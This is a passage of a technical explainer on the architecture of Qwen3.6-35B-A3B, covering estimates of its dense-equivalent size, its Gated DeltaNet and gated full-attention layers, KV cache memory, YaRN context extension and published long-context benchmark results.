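The rule goes back at least to a Stanford lecture by Albert Jiang of Mistral AI, in a video dated May 2024. According to a summary in Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2024), he called it a good rule of thumb for approximating a model's capability but said the result depends on training quality. The summary includes no experiment or derivation to support the rule. In April 2026 a Hacker News user, suprjami, still called it "the current rule of thumb", and another user replied that it was years old and probably no longer relevant.

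*Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a square root differently, to calculate an effective model size for deciding how long to train its models. It multiplies only the expert parameters by √(k/E), where k of E experts are active, and counts the rest in full. That formula would give Qwen3.6 an effective size of about 8 billion parameters. The paper justifies the formula by intuition and does not test it.

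Three published comparisons allow a rough check of the geometric mean. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Ant Group, reports two of them, an earlier result for DeepSeekMoE and a test with Ant's own model, Ling-mini-beta. The third is Alibaba's claim that Qwen3-Next matched or slightly beat the dense Qwen3-32B.

| Sparse model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Rule's estimate (billions) | Dense model with similar results (billions) |
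|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 16 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 7 |
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 | 0.85 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80 | 3 | 15.5 | 32 |

The rule works well for the first model and underestimates the other two, which are much sparser. The Ling-mini-beta result is the most informative because the Ant Group team trained both models on the same trillion tokens. Qwen3-Next differed from Qwen3-32B in training data and attention design as well as sparsity, so the gap in the last row has several possible causes. The rule can also overestimate, as when it gives 35 billion for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which suprjami judged about equal to Qwen's dense 27-billion-parameter model.

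Another problem is that the rule depends only on parameter counts. *The qs Inequality* (2026) estimated dense equivalents for two sparse models that Microsoft researchers trained in 2022. It compared each model's loss with that of a dense model of the same active size, then converted the difference into a difference in size using an older formula for how loss falls as dense models grow. By this estimate, the model with 350 million active parameters was equivalent to a dense model 5.3 times that size, while the factor for the model with 1.3 billion was 3.7. Both models had 128 experts and used one at a time, so the square-root rule would give them nearly the same factor.

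### What scaling laws say instead

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, proposed this one for mixture-of-experts models:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the fraction of experts that are inactive for each token, about 97% in Qwen3.6. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to their results. The first two terms fall as the model and its training data grow. The next two describe the effect of sparsity, and e is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became.

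Abnar and colleagues at Apple found that sparser models reached a lower loss with the same training computation. The best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, which left enough computation to train them on more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same at five training budgets.

The result changes if memory limits the model's total size. Abnar and colleagues found that sparsity then helps only up to a point, because a small model with too few active parameters does too little computation per token. That point is higher for larger models. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) likewise found that the ideal active share falls as models grow.

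A sparse model trained on more data can outperform a dense model with the same total number of parameters, although under the square-root rule it would always be weaker. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters and two sparse models of the same total size, with two and four experts per layer. With the same amount of computation, the sparse models could process more tokens, and both reached a lower loss than the dense one. These were small models with few experts, so the result doesn't show that Qwen3.6 would beat a dense 35-billion-parameter model.

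Tian and colleagues addressed the question of dense equivalents most directly. They trained more than 300 models and measured what they called efficiency leverage:

efficiency leverage = computation to train the dense model / computation to train the sparse model

where both models reach the same loss. If they train on the same number of tokens, this is roughly the dense model's size divided by the sparse model's active size. Leverage rose as the proportion of active experts fell, and also as the training budget grew. The size of the experts had a smaller effect, with the best results when an expert's inner width was between a sixth and a quarter of the model's vector width. Qwen3.6's experts, at 512 against 2,048, are at the upper end of that range.

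The team tested its formula, which predicted a leverage of more than 7, with Ling-mini-beta. This model has the same vector width as Qwen3.6 and a similar share of active experts (3.4%, against 3.5% in Qwen3.6). Its final loss was within 0.01 of the loss of a dense model with 7.2 times its active parameters. The same factor would make Qwen3.6 equivalent to a dense model of about 21 billion parameters, twice the square-root rule's estimate. This figure is very rough because Qwen3.6 has a different attention design and undisclosed training data, and probably had a much larger training budget, which should raise the factor.

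### Knowledge and reasoning

Even an accurate estimate based on loss would not apply equally to every task. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on the Ant Group team's benchmarks, slightly above the dense model's 44.0. But on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 35.7 to the dense model's 48.0.

How well a model recalls facts seems to depend mostly on its total parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 41 open mixture-of-experts models. Total size explained 67% of the variation in their scores, and active size explained 41%. On average, a sparse model recalled about as much as a dense model with the same total, or slightly more. Qwen3.6 would therefore recall about as much as a dense model with 35 billion parameters, though individual models can be far from the trend.

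Reasoning depends more on computation per token. Nohara, Suzuki and Yokota (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that among sparse models with the same training loss, those with more active computation reasoned more accurately. Reasoning also got worse when a model had too few training tokens for its total size, whereas memorisation kept improving as total size grew. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models also did worse at reading comprehension than denser ones with equal loss.

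Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning by default, and the extra tokens add computation. It is unclear how far this makes up for having few active parameters. In the Apple experiments, sparse models gained more from written reasoning than dense models with a similar number of active parameters did. Nohara and colleagues found that neither extra computation when answering nor reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers, changed the trends they had observed.

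## The attention layers: Gated DeltaNet and gated attention

The model's 30 Gated DeltaNet layers are easiest to understand as a modification of ordinary attention, which its 10 full-attention layers still use.

### Queries, keys and values

In ordinary attention, a layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value the layer copies into the result:

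o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_T v_T, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / (sum of the same expression over all T tokens)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The weights a come from a softmax, like the router's, so they are positive and sum to one. A layer usually has several heads, each doing this calculation with its own matrices.

The exponential makes exact recall possible. If one key's scaled score is 10 higher than the others, its weight is about 22,000 times each of theirs, so a single matching token can outweigh thousands of irrelevant ones.

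The drawback is that doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. The first token has one key to compare with, the second has two, and so on, so a text of T tokens takes T(T + 1)/2 comparisons per head. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens, 2 million for 2,000 tokens and 34 billion for the model's native limit of 262,144. The layer also has to keep every earlier key and value in memory, in a store called the KV cache.

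### Linear attention as a matrix memory

Linear attention removes the softmax and uses the plain dot product kᵢ·q as the weight. This allows a rearrangement:

o = v₁(k₁·q) + … + v_T(k_T·q) = (v₁k₁ᵀ + … + v_T k_Tᵀ) q = S q

The product v kᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. Since the sum in brackets doesn't involve the query, the layer can build it up as it reads:

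S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

The size of S and the work per token stay constant, even after a million tokens. S acts as a memory in which keys are addresses. If all the keys have length one and are perpendicular to each other, multiplying S by a key returns exactly the value that the layer stored with it.

A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so with more than d keys, some must overlap. A query for one key then also returns parts of the values stored with others. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) calls these overlaps "memory collisions". Plain linear attention makes them worse because it adds new values without removing old ones. If a text first gives x the value 3 and later the value 5, a query for x returns the sum of the two stored values.

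### The delta rule and the gate

The delta rule corrects the memory instead of adding to it. Before writing, the layer reads what the memory returns for the new key and subtracts that from the new value. It then writes only the difference:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ

The writing strength β ranges from 0, which leaves the memory unchanged, to 1, which completely replaces the old value with the new one. The rule dates from 1960, and Schlag and colleagues applied it to linear attention in 2021. Yang and colleagues pointed out that each update is one step of gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, on the squared error between what the memory returns for k and the correct value v. In effect, the layer trains a small linear model on the text as it processes each token.

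The delta rule changes only what lies along one key at a time, so it clears the memory slowly when a text moves to a new subject. Gated DeltaNet therefore adds a gate α, also between 0 and 1, which shrinks the whole memory before each write:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The layer computes α and β from the current token's vector, so a token can erase nearly all of the memory or leave it almost unchanged. With α fixed at 0.99, old content would fade to half its strength in about 69 tokens, compared with about 690 at 0.999.

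Suppose, for example, that the vectors are two-dimensional and the memory holds the value (4, 2) for the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 3) for the key (0, 1). The matrix S then has the rows (4, 1) and (2, 3). A new token arrives with the key (1, 0), the value (0, 6), α = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fade the memory | 0.9 × S | rows (3.6, 0.9) and (1.8, 2.7) |
| Read the old value for the key | faded S × (1, 0) | (3.6, 1.8) |
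| Find the error | (0, 6) − (3.6, 1.8) | (−3.6, 4.2) |
| Scale it by β | 0.5 × (−3.6, 4.2) | (−1.8, 2.1) |
| Write it at the key | add to the first column | rows (1.8, 0.9) and (3.9, 2.7) |

A query of (1, 0) now returns (1.8, 3.9), halfway between the faded old value and the new one. A query of (0, 1) returns (0.9, 2.7), the other stored value, also faded. Plain linear attention would have returned (4, 8) for the first query, the sum of the old and new values.

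### The Gated DeltaNet layers in this model

The layer computes queries, keys and values by matrix multiplication, then passes each of them through a short convolution, a small learned filter that mixes a token's numbers with those of the few tokens just before it. This gives the layer direct access to local patterns, such as which word came immediately before, that a single shared memory handles poorly. The layer then applies the SiLU function to all three and scales every query and key to length one. Because the keys have length one, reading the memory with the same key right after a write returns (1 − β) times the faded old value plus β times the new one.

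According to the model card that Unsloth reproduces, each Gated DeltaNet layer has 32 value heads and 16 query-and-key heads, all with 128 dimensions. Two value heads therefore share each query-and-key head. Every value head has its own memory matrix of 128 × 128 numbers and its own α and β, so some heads can hold information for a long time while others forget quickly. The 32 pairs of α and β are the 64 control signals counted earlier.

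The 32 memory matrices in each Gated DeltaNet layer contain 524,288 numbers in total, and the 30 layers together hold about 15.7 million. The KV cache of the ten full-attention layers reaches that size after about 1,500 tokens and keeps growing. After reading from its memory, a Gated DeltaNet layer normalises the result, multiplies it by an output gate and converts it back to 2,048 numbers.

Updating the memory one token at a time would use a graphics processor inefficiently when the model reads a long prompt. Yang and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by splitting the text into chunks. It computes all the outputs in a chunk together with large matrix multiplications and passes only the memory matrix to the next chunk. The result is mathematically the same as updating token by token.

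### What a fixed-size memory loses

Yang and colleagues compared three designs to test the gate and the delta rule separately. Mamba2 has only the gate, DeltaNet has only the delta rule, and Gated DeltaNet has both. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each model had to retrieve one fact hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens.

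| Hidden item and surrounding text | Mamba2 (gate) | DeltaNet (delta rule) | Gated DeltaNet (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repetitive filler | 65.4 | 99.0 | 91.4 |
| Number in real essays | 56.2 | 18.6 | 92.2 |
| Long random identifier in real essays | 4.6 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

Repetitive filler adds little else to store, so fading the memory only does harm, and DeltaNet did best. Real essays fill the memory with other material, which DeltaNet can't clear because it has no gate. Gated DeltaNet did best on both tests with essays, but still found fewer than a third of the random identifiers. Gated DeltaNet's score for numbers in essays fell from 92.2 to 29.6 at about 8,000 tokens, twice the length of its training texts.

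The example above shows how this loss happens. Suppose we start with the original memory, with rows (4, 1) and (2, 3), and write the value (5, 0) at a third key, (0.6, 0.8), with α and β both set to 1. The new key then returns (5, 0), but the key (1, 0), which used to return (4, 2), returns (5.08, −0.16). Two dimensions can't contain three independent keys, so storing one item exactly has damaged another. Each head in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 128 dimensions, but the same thing must happen once a text contains enough different items.

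The loss also shows on realistic tasks. On six tests of finding information in documents cut to about 2,000 tokens, Yang and colleagues' Gated DeltaNet model averaged 30.6, compared with 37.0 for a standard transformer. A model combining Gated DeltaNet with sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the most recent tokens, averaged 39.0. The window was about 2,000 tokens long, so it covered the whole text in these tests.

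A better update rule doesn't seem to close this gap. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) introduces a successor whose update rule separates erasing from writing. In its tests of models with 1.3 billion parameters, the new rule raised the average score on similar retrieval tasks from 28.1 to 29.9, while adding sliding-window attention to the original Gated DeltaNet raised it to 39.1.

### The ten full-attention layers

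The full-attention layers use the softmax calculation described at the start of this section. Each layer has 16 query heads and 2 key-value heads, so eight query heads share each set of keys and values. The query heads can still attend to different tokens, and the layer stores an eighth of the keys and values it would need if every query head had its own.

The softmax formula doesn't account for word order, so shuffling the earlier tokens would leave the result unchanged if their keys and values stayed the same. The full-attention layers therefore use rotary position encoding, which treats each pair of numbers in a query or key as a point on a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Gated DeltaNet doesn't have this problem because it updates its memory in order.

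If a pair turns by 0.1 radians per token, a query at position 103 turns by 10.3 radians and a key at position 100 turns by 10.0. Their positions affect their dot product only through the difference of 0.3 radians, which is the same for positions 5,003 and 5,000. The layer can therefore learn patterns such as "three tokens back" that apply anywhere in a text. Pairs turn at different speeds, so some distinguish neighbouring tokens and others distinguish distant parts of the text.

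Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rotates only 64 of the 256 dimensions in each head, or 32 pairs. The other 192 match queries with keys by content alone. Alibaba Cloud introduced this arrangement with Qwen3-Next and said it helps the model handle sequences longer than those it was trained on. YaRN extends the context further by rescaling the rotation angles.

### The output gate and attention sinks

In a full-attention layer, the attention weights have to sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. Trained models often put the unneeded weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

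The output gate gives the layer another way to contribute nothing:

gated output = o ⊙ σ(W x)

Here o contains the results of all the heads, x is the current token's vector, W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function, as in the shared expert's gate. If the gate's values are near zero, the layer adds almost nothing to the token's vector, regardless of how the softmax distributes its weights.

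Alibaba's evidence for this design comes from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025), in which the Qwen team and its collaborators compared more than 30 variants of mixture-of-experts and dense models. The main experiments used a model with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active, trained on 400 billion tokens. All the models in the study used full attention in every layer.

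| Measure | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the first token | 46.7% | 4.8% |
| Largest activation, averaged over layers | 1,053 | 94 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 6.026 | 5.761 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.8 | 60.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 52.9 | 55.3 |

The gate's 201 million extra parameters don't by themselves explain the improvement. Using the same number of parameters for more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953, and adding four experts, which took twice as many parameters, lowered it only to 5.964.

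Qiu and colleagues gave two explanations. The first is that the gate adds a non-linear step between the value matrix and the output matrix. Without that step, the two matrices together can do no more than a single, restricted matrix. The second is that the gate filters heavily, with an average value of only 0.116. When the researchers kept the gate from falling below 0.5, the first token's share of attention went back up to 45.1% and much of the improvement in perplexity disappeared.

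Gated models also trained more reliably, probably because their activations were smaller. Very large numbers cause rounding errors in the 16-bit format that training uses. In a 48-layer dense model, doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without the gate, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with it.

Removing the sinks made little difference at text lengths the models had trained on. On RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tests with adjustable text lengths, the model with the gate scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens and the model without it scored 79.5. After Qiu and colleagues used YaRN to extend both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated model scored 31.7. The researchers suggested that the ungated model relied on its sinks to balance the attention weights and that YaRN upset this balance, but they had no rigorous explanation.

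In experiments, a separate gate value for each number in the attention output worked slightly better than one value per head. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B appears to use a separate value for each number, since its gate has 4,096 values, as many as the combined output of its 16 heads.

### Why three to one

Only 10 of the 40 layers use full attention, so the KV cache and the computation that grows with the square of the text length are both a quarter of what they would be if all 40 did. Alibaba kept some full attention because linear attention is poor at recall, and it chose the 3:1 ratio of linear to full attention layers based on its Qwen3-Next experiments. In those experiments, Gated DeltaNet also learned better from examples in the prompt than sliding-window attention or Mamba2. The Qwen3-Next announcement includes no figures for these findings.

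Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) published a more detailed test two months earlier in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. They trained 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The models used six kinds of linear attention, with either no full attention or ratios of linear to full attention from 24:1 to 3:1. Ordinary language ability hardly depended on the ratio. At the smaller size, a model with only Gated DeltaNet averaged 44.2% on six standard benchmarks, and a transformer averaged 44.4%. But recall improved clearly as the share of full attention rose.

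Wang and colleagues recommended a ratio of linear to full attention between 3:1 and 6:1, which they found gave recall about as good as a transformer's. They tried no mixture with a larger share of full attention than 3:1, so their study can't show whether 2:1 or 1:1 would improve recall further. They also found that the linear attention that worked best on its own was not necessarily the best in a mixture.

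*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, compared Gated DeltaNet with sliding-window attention as the partner for full attention. The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same data, both with full attention in every fourth layer. The other three layers were Gated DeltaNet in one model, following Qwen3.5, and sliding-window attention in the other, following the open model OLMo 3. On RULER at 64,000 tokens, the Gated DeltaNet model scored 57.0 and the sliding-window model 36.1. The setup favoured the Gated DeltaNet model, because the researchers tuned the training settings for it and reused them for the other, which also received about 16% less computation. They therefore avoided ranking the two, but these differences probably don't explain the whole 21-point gap.

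A theoretical result also supports mixing the two kinds of layer, which can do more together than either can alone. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes an artificial task in which a model must track whether a running count is odd or even, and later retrieve one requested bit from the input. A Qwen-style hybrid can solve it with a fixed number of written reasoning steps, however long the input is. With gated attention alone, the number of steps must grow at least polynomially with the input length, and no similar solution exists for Gated DeltaNet alone. The proof assumes fixed-precision numbers, and few practical tasks have exactly this form.

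### Switching off one kind of layer

Researchers have tested what each kind of layer contributes by disabling it in a trained model. Most of these experiments used smaller Qwen3.5 models, which have the same 3:1 pattern as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, tested the smallest Qwen3.5 model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 full-attention layers. Removing either kind of layer reduced the model's GSM8K score from 35% to zero and its MMLU score from 49% to about the level of guessing. Perplexity rose from 7.6 to 625 without the full-attention layers, and to 268,337 without the Gated DeltaNet layers.

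This doesn't show that Gated DeltaNet matters hundreds of times more, because the test removed three times as many layers of that kind, along with their feed-forward networks. Those layers included the model's first, which is unusually important. When Borobia and colleagues removed six layers at random, perplexity averaged only about 350 in the runs that kept the first layer. By that comparison, the six full-attention layers are somewhat more important than six typical layers.

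Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, used a more precise method that disabled the attention step but left the feed-forward networks in place. They gave Qwen3.5-9B eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. When they disabled the first three Gated DeltaNet layers in this way and left all the full-attention layers intact, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly.

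They also found that a second group of three Gated DeltaNet layers, just before the full-attention layer that performs the lookup, determines what that layer looks up. The researchers ran two prompts with the same list but different questions. When they copied this group's output at the last token from one prompt into the other, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying the output of any other group had no effect. Gated DeltaNet therefore contributes to exact recall by building the query that full attention uses to find the answer.

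Disabling the second group didn't stop the 9B model from answering correctly, because later full-attention layers made up for it. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, disabling the corresponding group cut accuracy to 13%. Larger models built queries across a chain of such groups, each preceding a different full-attention layer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with ten groups, may work the same way, but the study didn't include it.

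### What attention recalls and recurrence controls

The full-attention layers keep information about a text in a KV cache, and the linear layers keep it in a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested what each is useful for in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They had a model read some context, then erased either the KV cache or the recurrent state. The model then read a question with all its layers working normally.

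The table shows the percentage of successful answers for two of the models. Qwen3.5-4B belongs to the same family as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Kimi-Linear-48B is closer to it in size and uses a refined form of Gated DeltaNet.

| Task | Model | Both records | KV cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a dictionary | Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 89 | 0 |
| | Kimi-Linear-48B | 99 | 94 | 0 |
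| Give the item at a position in a list | Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| | Kimi-Linear-48B | 95 | 91 | 0 |
| Answer in a requested language | Qwen3.5-4B | 97 | 1 | 70 |
| | Kimi-Linear-48B | 94 | 0 | 77 |
| Keep up a persona, such as a pirate | Qwen3.5-4B | 69 | 14 | 49 |
| | Kimi-Linear-48B | 99 | 14 | 80 |

Exact facts survived only in the KV cache, while instructions about how to answer survived mainly in the recurrent state. With only the KV cache, Qwen3.5-9B could usually name the language requested in the context, but it still answered in English. Qwen3.5-27B showed the same overall pattern. The separation was less clear in the largest Falcon-H1 model, which runs both mechanisms side by side in every layer.

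Erasing one record puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which might cause some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues ran a second test that erased nothing. They prepared two contexts with different dictionaries and different requested languages, then combined the KV cache from the first with the recurrent state from the second. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B used the dictionary value from the first context and the language from the second every time. Qwen3.5-27B did so in about 95% of cases.

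The recurrent state does keep a rough impression of the content. After reading a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream" but not "sleep", Qwen3.5-9B with only its recurrent state usually said that "sleep" had been in the list. It made this kind of mistake on 89% of lists of related words, but on only 1% of lists of unrelated words. Qwen3.5-27B made it on 29% of the related lists, so the effect may be weaker in larger models.

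These results fit with those of Zeng and colleagues. In the erasing test, the linear layers still processed the question, so they could build a query from it, but they couldn't supply the answer from their own memory of the context.

An experiment on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has the same architecture as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, suggests something similar. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Jia Qing Yap added a vector to the model's internal activations to make it act more independently. Adding the vector while the model read the prompt made the model use its tools more and ask the user for help less. Adding it only while the model wrote had no measurable effect. Yap concluded that the model's behavior is set while it reads the prompt and that Gated DeltaNet carries this information forward. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the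 second, because reading a prompt also fills the KV cache, and Yap didn't test the cache and the Gated DeltaNet state separately.

### Exact recall depends on ten layers

If the layers in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B divide the work as they do in related models, the model can retrieve an exact file name, number or line of code from far back in a text only through its ten full-attention layers, which have two key-value heads each, or 20 in all. The 30 Gated DeltaNet layers can preserve the subject, language and instructions, but they have to overwrite details as the text grows.

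Limited space isn't the only reason the recurrent state fails to recall exact items. In tests by Afendulev and colleagues, it failed even on lists of four to ten short items, which should fit easily in its memory. Models with only linear attention can recall at least some such items. The linear layers seem not to learn to store exact items when full attention is available during training, so a larger memory alone might not help.

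Ten full-attention layers may still be enough for most purposes. Alibaba Cloud reported that Qwen3-Next, which uses full attention in 12 of its 48 layers, beat Qwen3-30B-A3B on RULER at every length tested, even though the older model uses full attention in all 48. Qwen3-Next also has more than twice as many total parameters, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the attention design.

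## Long context and reasoning kept across turns

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a native context length of 262,144 tokens, including both input and output. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, puts this at about 393 A4 pages. The memory needed for a text of that length depends mostly on the ten full-attention layers, because only their KV cache grows as the text gets longer.

### The size of the KV cache

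For each token, every full-attention layer stores a key and a value of 256 numbers in each of its two key-value heads. At two bytes per number, the whole model stores

10 layers × 2 heads × 256 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 20,480 bytes per token

or about 20 KB. The last column of the table shows what the cache would take up if all 40 layers used the same full attention.

| Tokens | KV cache | With full attention in all 40 layers |
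|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.7 GB | 2.7 GB |
| 131,072 | 2.7 GB | 10.7 GB |
| 262,144 | 5.4 GB | 21.5 GB |
| 1,010,000 | 20.7 GB | 82.7 GB |

The 15.7 million numbers in the Gated DeltaNet memory take up 31 MB at two bytes each, or 63 MB at four, however long the text is. *HYPIC* (2026), a study of cache reuse in hybrid models, reports matching figures for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B of 1 MiB for each Gated DeltaNet layer and 256 MiB for each full-attention layer at 128K tokens. Gated DeltaNet layers also store the recent inputs to their short convolutions, as *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes, but these add only a megabyte or two.

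Each conversation needs its own cache, so a server handling ten full-length conversations at once would need 54 GB of cache. A single user needs much less, and the blog post *Qwen 3.6 35B on RTX 5060 Ti* describes fitting the full native context on one consumer graphics card with heavily compressed weights.

Total memory use can grow faster than the cache. In one user's Mac test listed in oMLX's community benchmarks, peak memory rose from 65.6 GB at 1,000 tokens to 76.8 GB at 128,000. The cache accounts for only about 2.7 GB of that increase. Temporary working memory for processing the prompt probably accounts for much of the rest.

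### Why unseen positions cause trouble

Alibaba says users can extend the context to 1,010,000 tokens with YaRN, which changes the rotary position encoding in the full-attention layers. That encoding rotates 32 pairs of numbers in each query and key. According to the settings in Qwen's model card, which Unsloth reproduces, the pairs turn at these speeds:

speed of pair i = 10,000,000^(−i/32) radians per token, for i from 0 to 31

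Pair 0 completes a turn about every six tokens, or some 42,000 turns over the native context length, so training covers every angle many times. Pair 22 completes only 0.64 of a turn over the same length. Between two tokens 400,000 positions apart, it turns through 0.98 of a circle, an angle that never occurs in a text of native length. The attention formula still produces a score for that angle, but the model wasn't trained on it, so the score may not be sensible.

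*Jet-Long* (2026) reports the perplexity of the older Qwen3-8B-Base on a collection of books. It stayed near 9 up to 64,000 tokens, then rose to 19 at 96,000 and 79 at 128,000. With the different method of rescaling positions that the paper proposes, perplexity was 8.5 at 128,000.

### How YaRN rescales the positions

The simplest remedy would be to slow every pair to a quarter of its speed, so that a text four times as long covered only familiar angles. But pair 0 would then turn by 0.25 radians per token instead of 1, and the model would find it harder to tell neighbouring tokens apart. YaRN avoids this by treating fast and slow pairs differently:

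1. It calculates how many turns each pair makes within the native context length.
2. It leaves the fastest pairs alone, usually those that make more than 32 turns. They have already passed through every angle many times.
3. It divides the speed of the slowest pairs, usually those that make less than one turn, by the chosen factor.
4. It slows the pairs in between by intermediate amounts.
5. It slightly enlarges the rotated parts of queries and keys, which sharpens the attention weights. Otherwise they would tend to spread more thinly over the extra tokens.

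With a factor of 4.0 and the usual thresholds, 15 of the 32 pairs keep their rotation speed, 10 slow to a quarter of it, and 7 fall in between. Pair 22 takes 1,048,576 tokens to complete the 0.64 of a turn it used to complete in 262,144. The enlargement factor in the last step is 0.1 × ln 4 + 1, or about 1.14.

YaRN changes the model's configuration but not its parameters. It rescales rotary encoding, which the Gated DeltaNet layers and 192 dimensions of each full-attention head don't use.

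Alibaba warns that the common open-source frameworks apply the same YaRN factor to every text, which may harm results on short ones. With a factor of 4.0, the slowest pairs turn as far between tokens 100,000 positions apart as they normally do at 25,000, even in a text that doesn't need YaRN. The faster pairs are unchanged, so the model gets combinations of angles it wasn't trained on. Alibaba doesn't say how large the loss is. It recommends enabling YaRN only when needed and choosing the smallest suitable factor, such as 2.0 for texts of about 524,000 tokens.

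An extended context also works less well than a native one. In the gated-attention experiments described earlier, even the better model's RULER score fell sharply after YaRN quadrupled its context length. *TuringLLM* (2026), however, reports that YaRN effectively extended a sparse model with about 2 billion active parameters well beyond its training length without further training.

### How well the model uses long texts

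Alibaba's benchmark tables for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B include no dedicated test of long documents. The coding-agent tests allowed contexts of 200,000 tokens or more, but the tables don't show how much of that the tasks used. The closest tests are two long-video benchmarks. The model scored 86.2 on MLVU and 71.4 on LVBench, almost the same as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

Sandlund (2026) ran the most detailed independent test in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, giving Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 complete documents of three lengths. Most tasks in the RULER benchmark involve finding hidden facts, but some involve following chains of variables or counting words. OOLONG-synth combines many short items into one document, with questions about the whole set, such as how many items belong to a category. The table shows scores out of 100.

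| Test | Model | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 40,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.3 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.4 |
| OOLONG-synth | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.6 | 55.8 | 38.8 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 71.8 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| | Random answers | 22.6 | 22.5 | 18.4 |

In Sandlund's tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B nearly matched GPT-5.4 on RULER but was much weaker on OOLONG-synth, which requires combining information from a whole document. The gap on OOLONG-synth was wider at 40,000 tokens, though how much wider is uncertain because Sandlund used only 30 questions per length. Qwen ran in non-thinking mode, which Sandlund found worked better here, but it still wrote out some reasoning before answering. The hosting service allowed at most 64,000 tokens, and the test went up to only about 40,000, less than a sixth of the model's native context length.

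Other models also find information in a long context more reliably than they combine it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, which retrieved a hidden item every time at up to 28,000 tokens. But on a task that required following a variable through six steps, its accuracy had fallen to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. A perfect retrieval score is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason over a long document.

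Sandlund also fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to split a document among copies of itself, each with a context of only 8,000 tokens. At 40,000 tokens, this version scored 53.5 on OOLONG-synth, while the original model scored 38.8 with the full document. At 320,000 tokens, it scored 47.0, about level with GPT-5.4's 47.9. For questions about every item in a document, dividing the work may be more effective than a longer context. However, errors in the parts add up. On RULER's task of finding the most common words, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 100 at 10,000 tokens to 18 at 320,000.

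Artificial Analysis tests reasoning over sets of real documents that total about 100,000 tokens per question. Design for Online's *Qwen: Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, which republishes the company's data, lists a score of 63.7% in thinking mode. The same site's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B (Non-reasoning)* lists 56.7% in non-thinking mode, so written reasoning seems to help on this test. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)* lists 62.7% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in thinking mode. The one-point difference between generations is too small to show an improvement.

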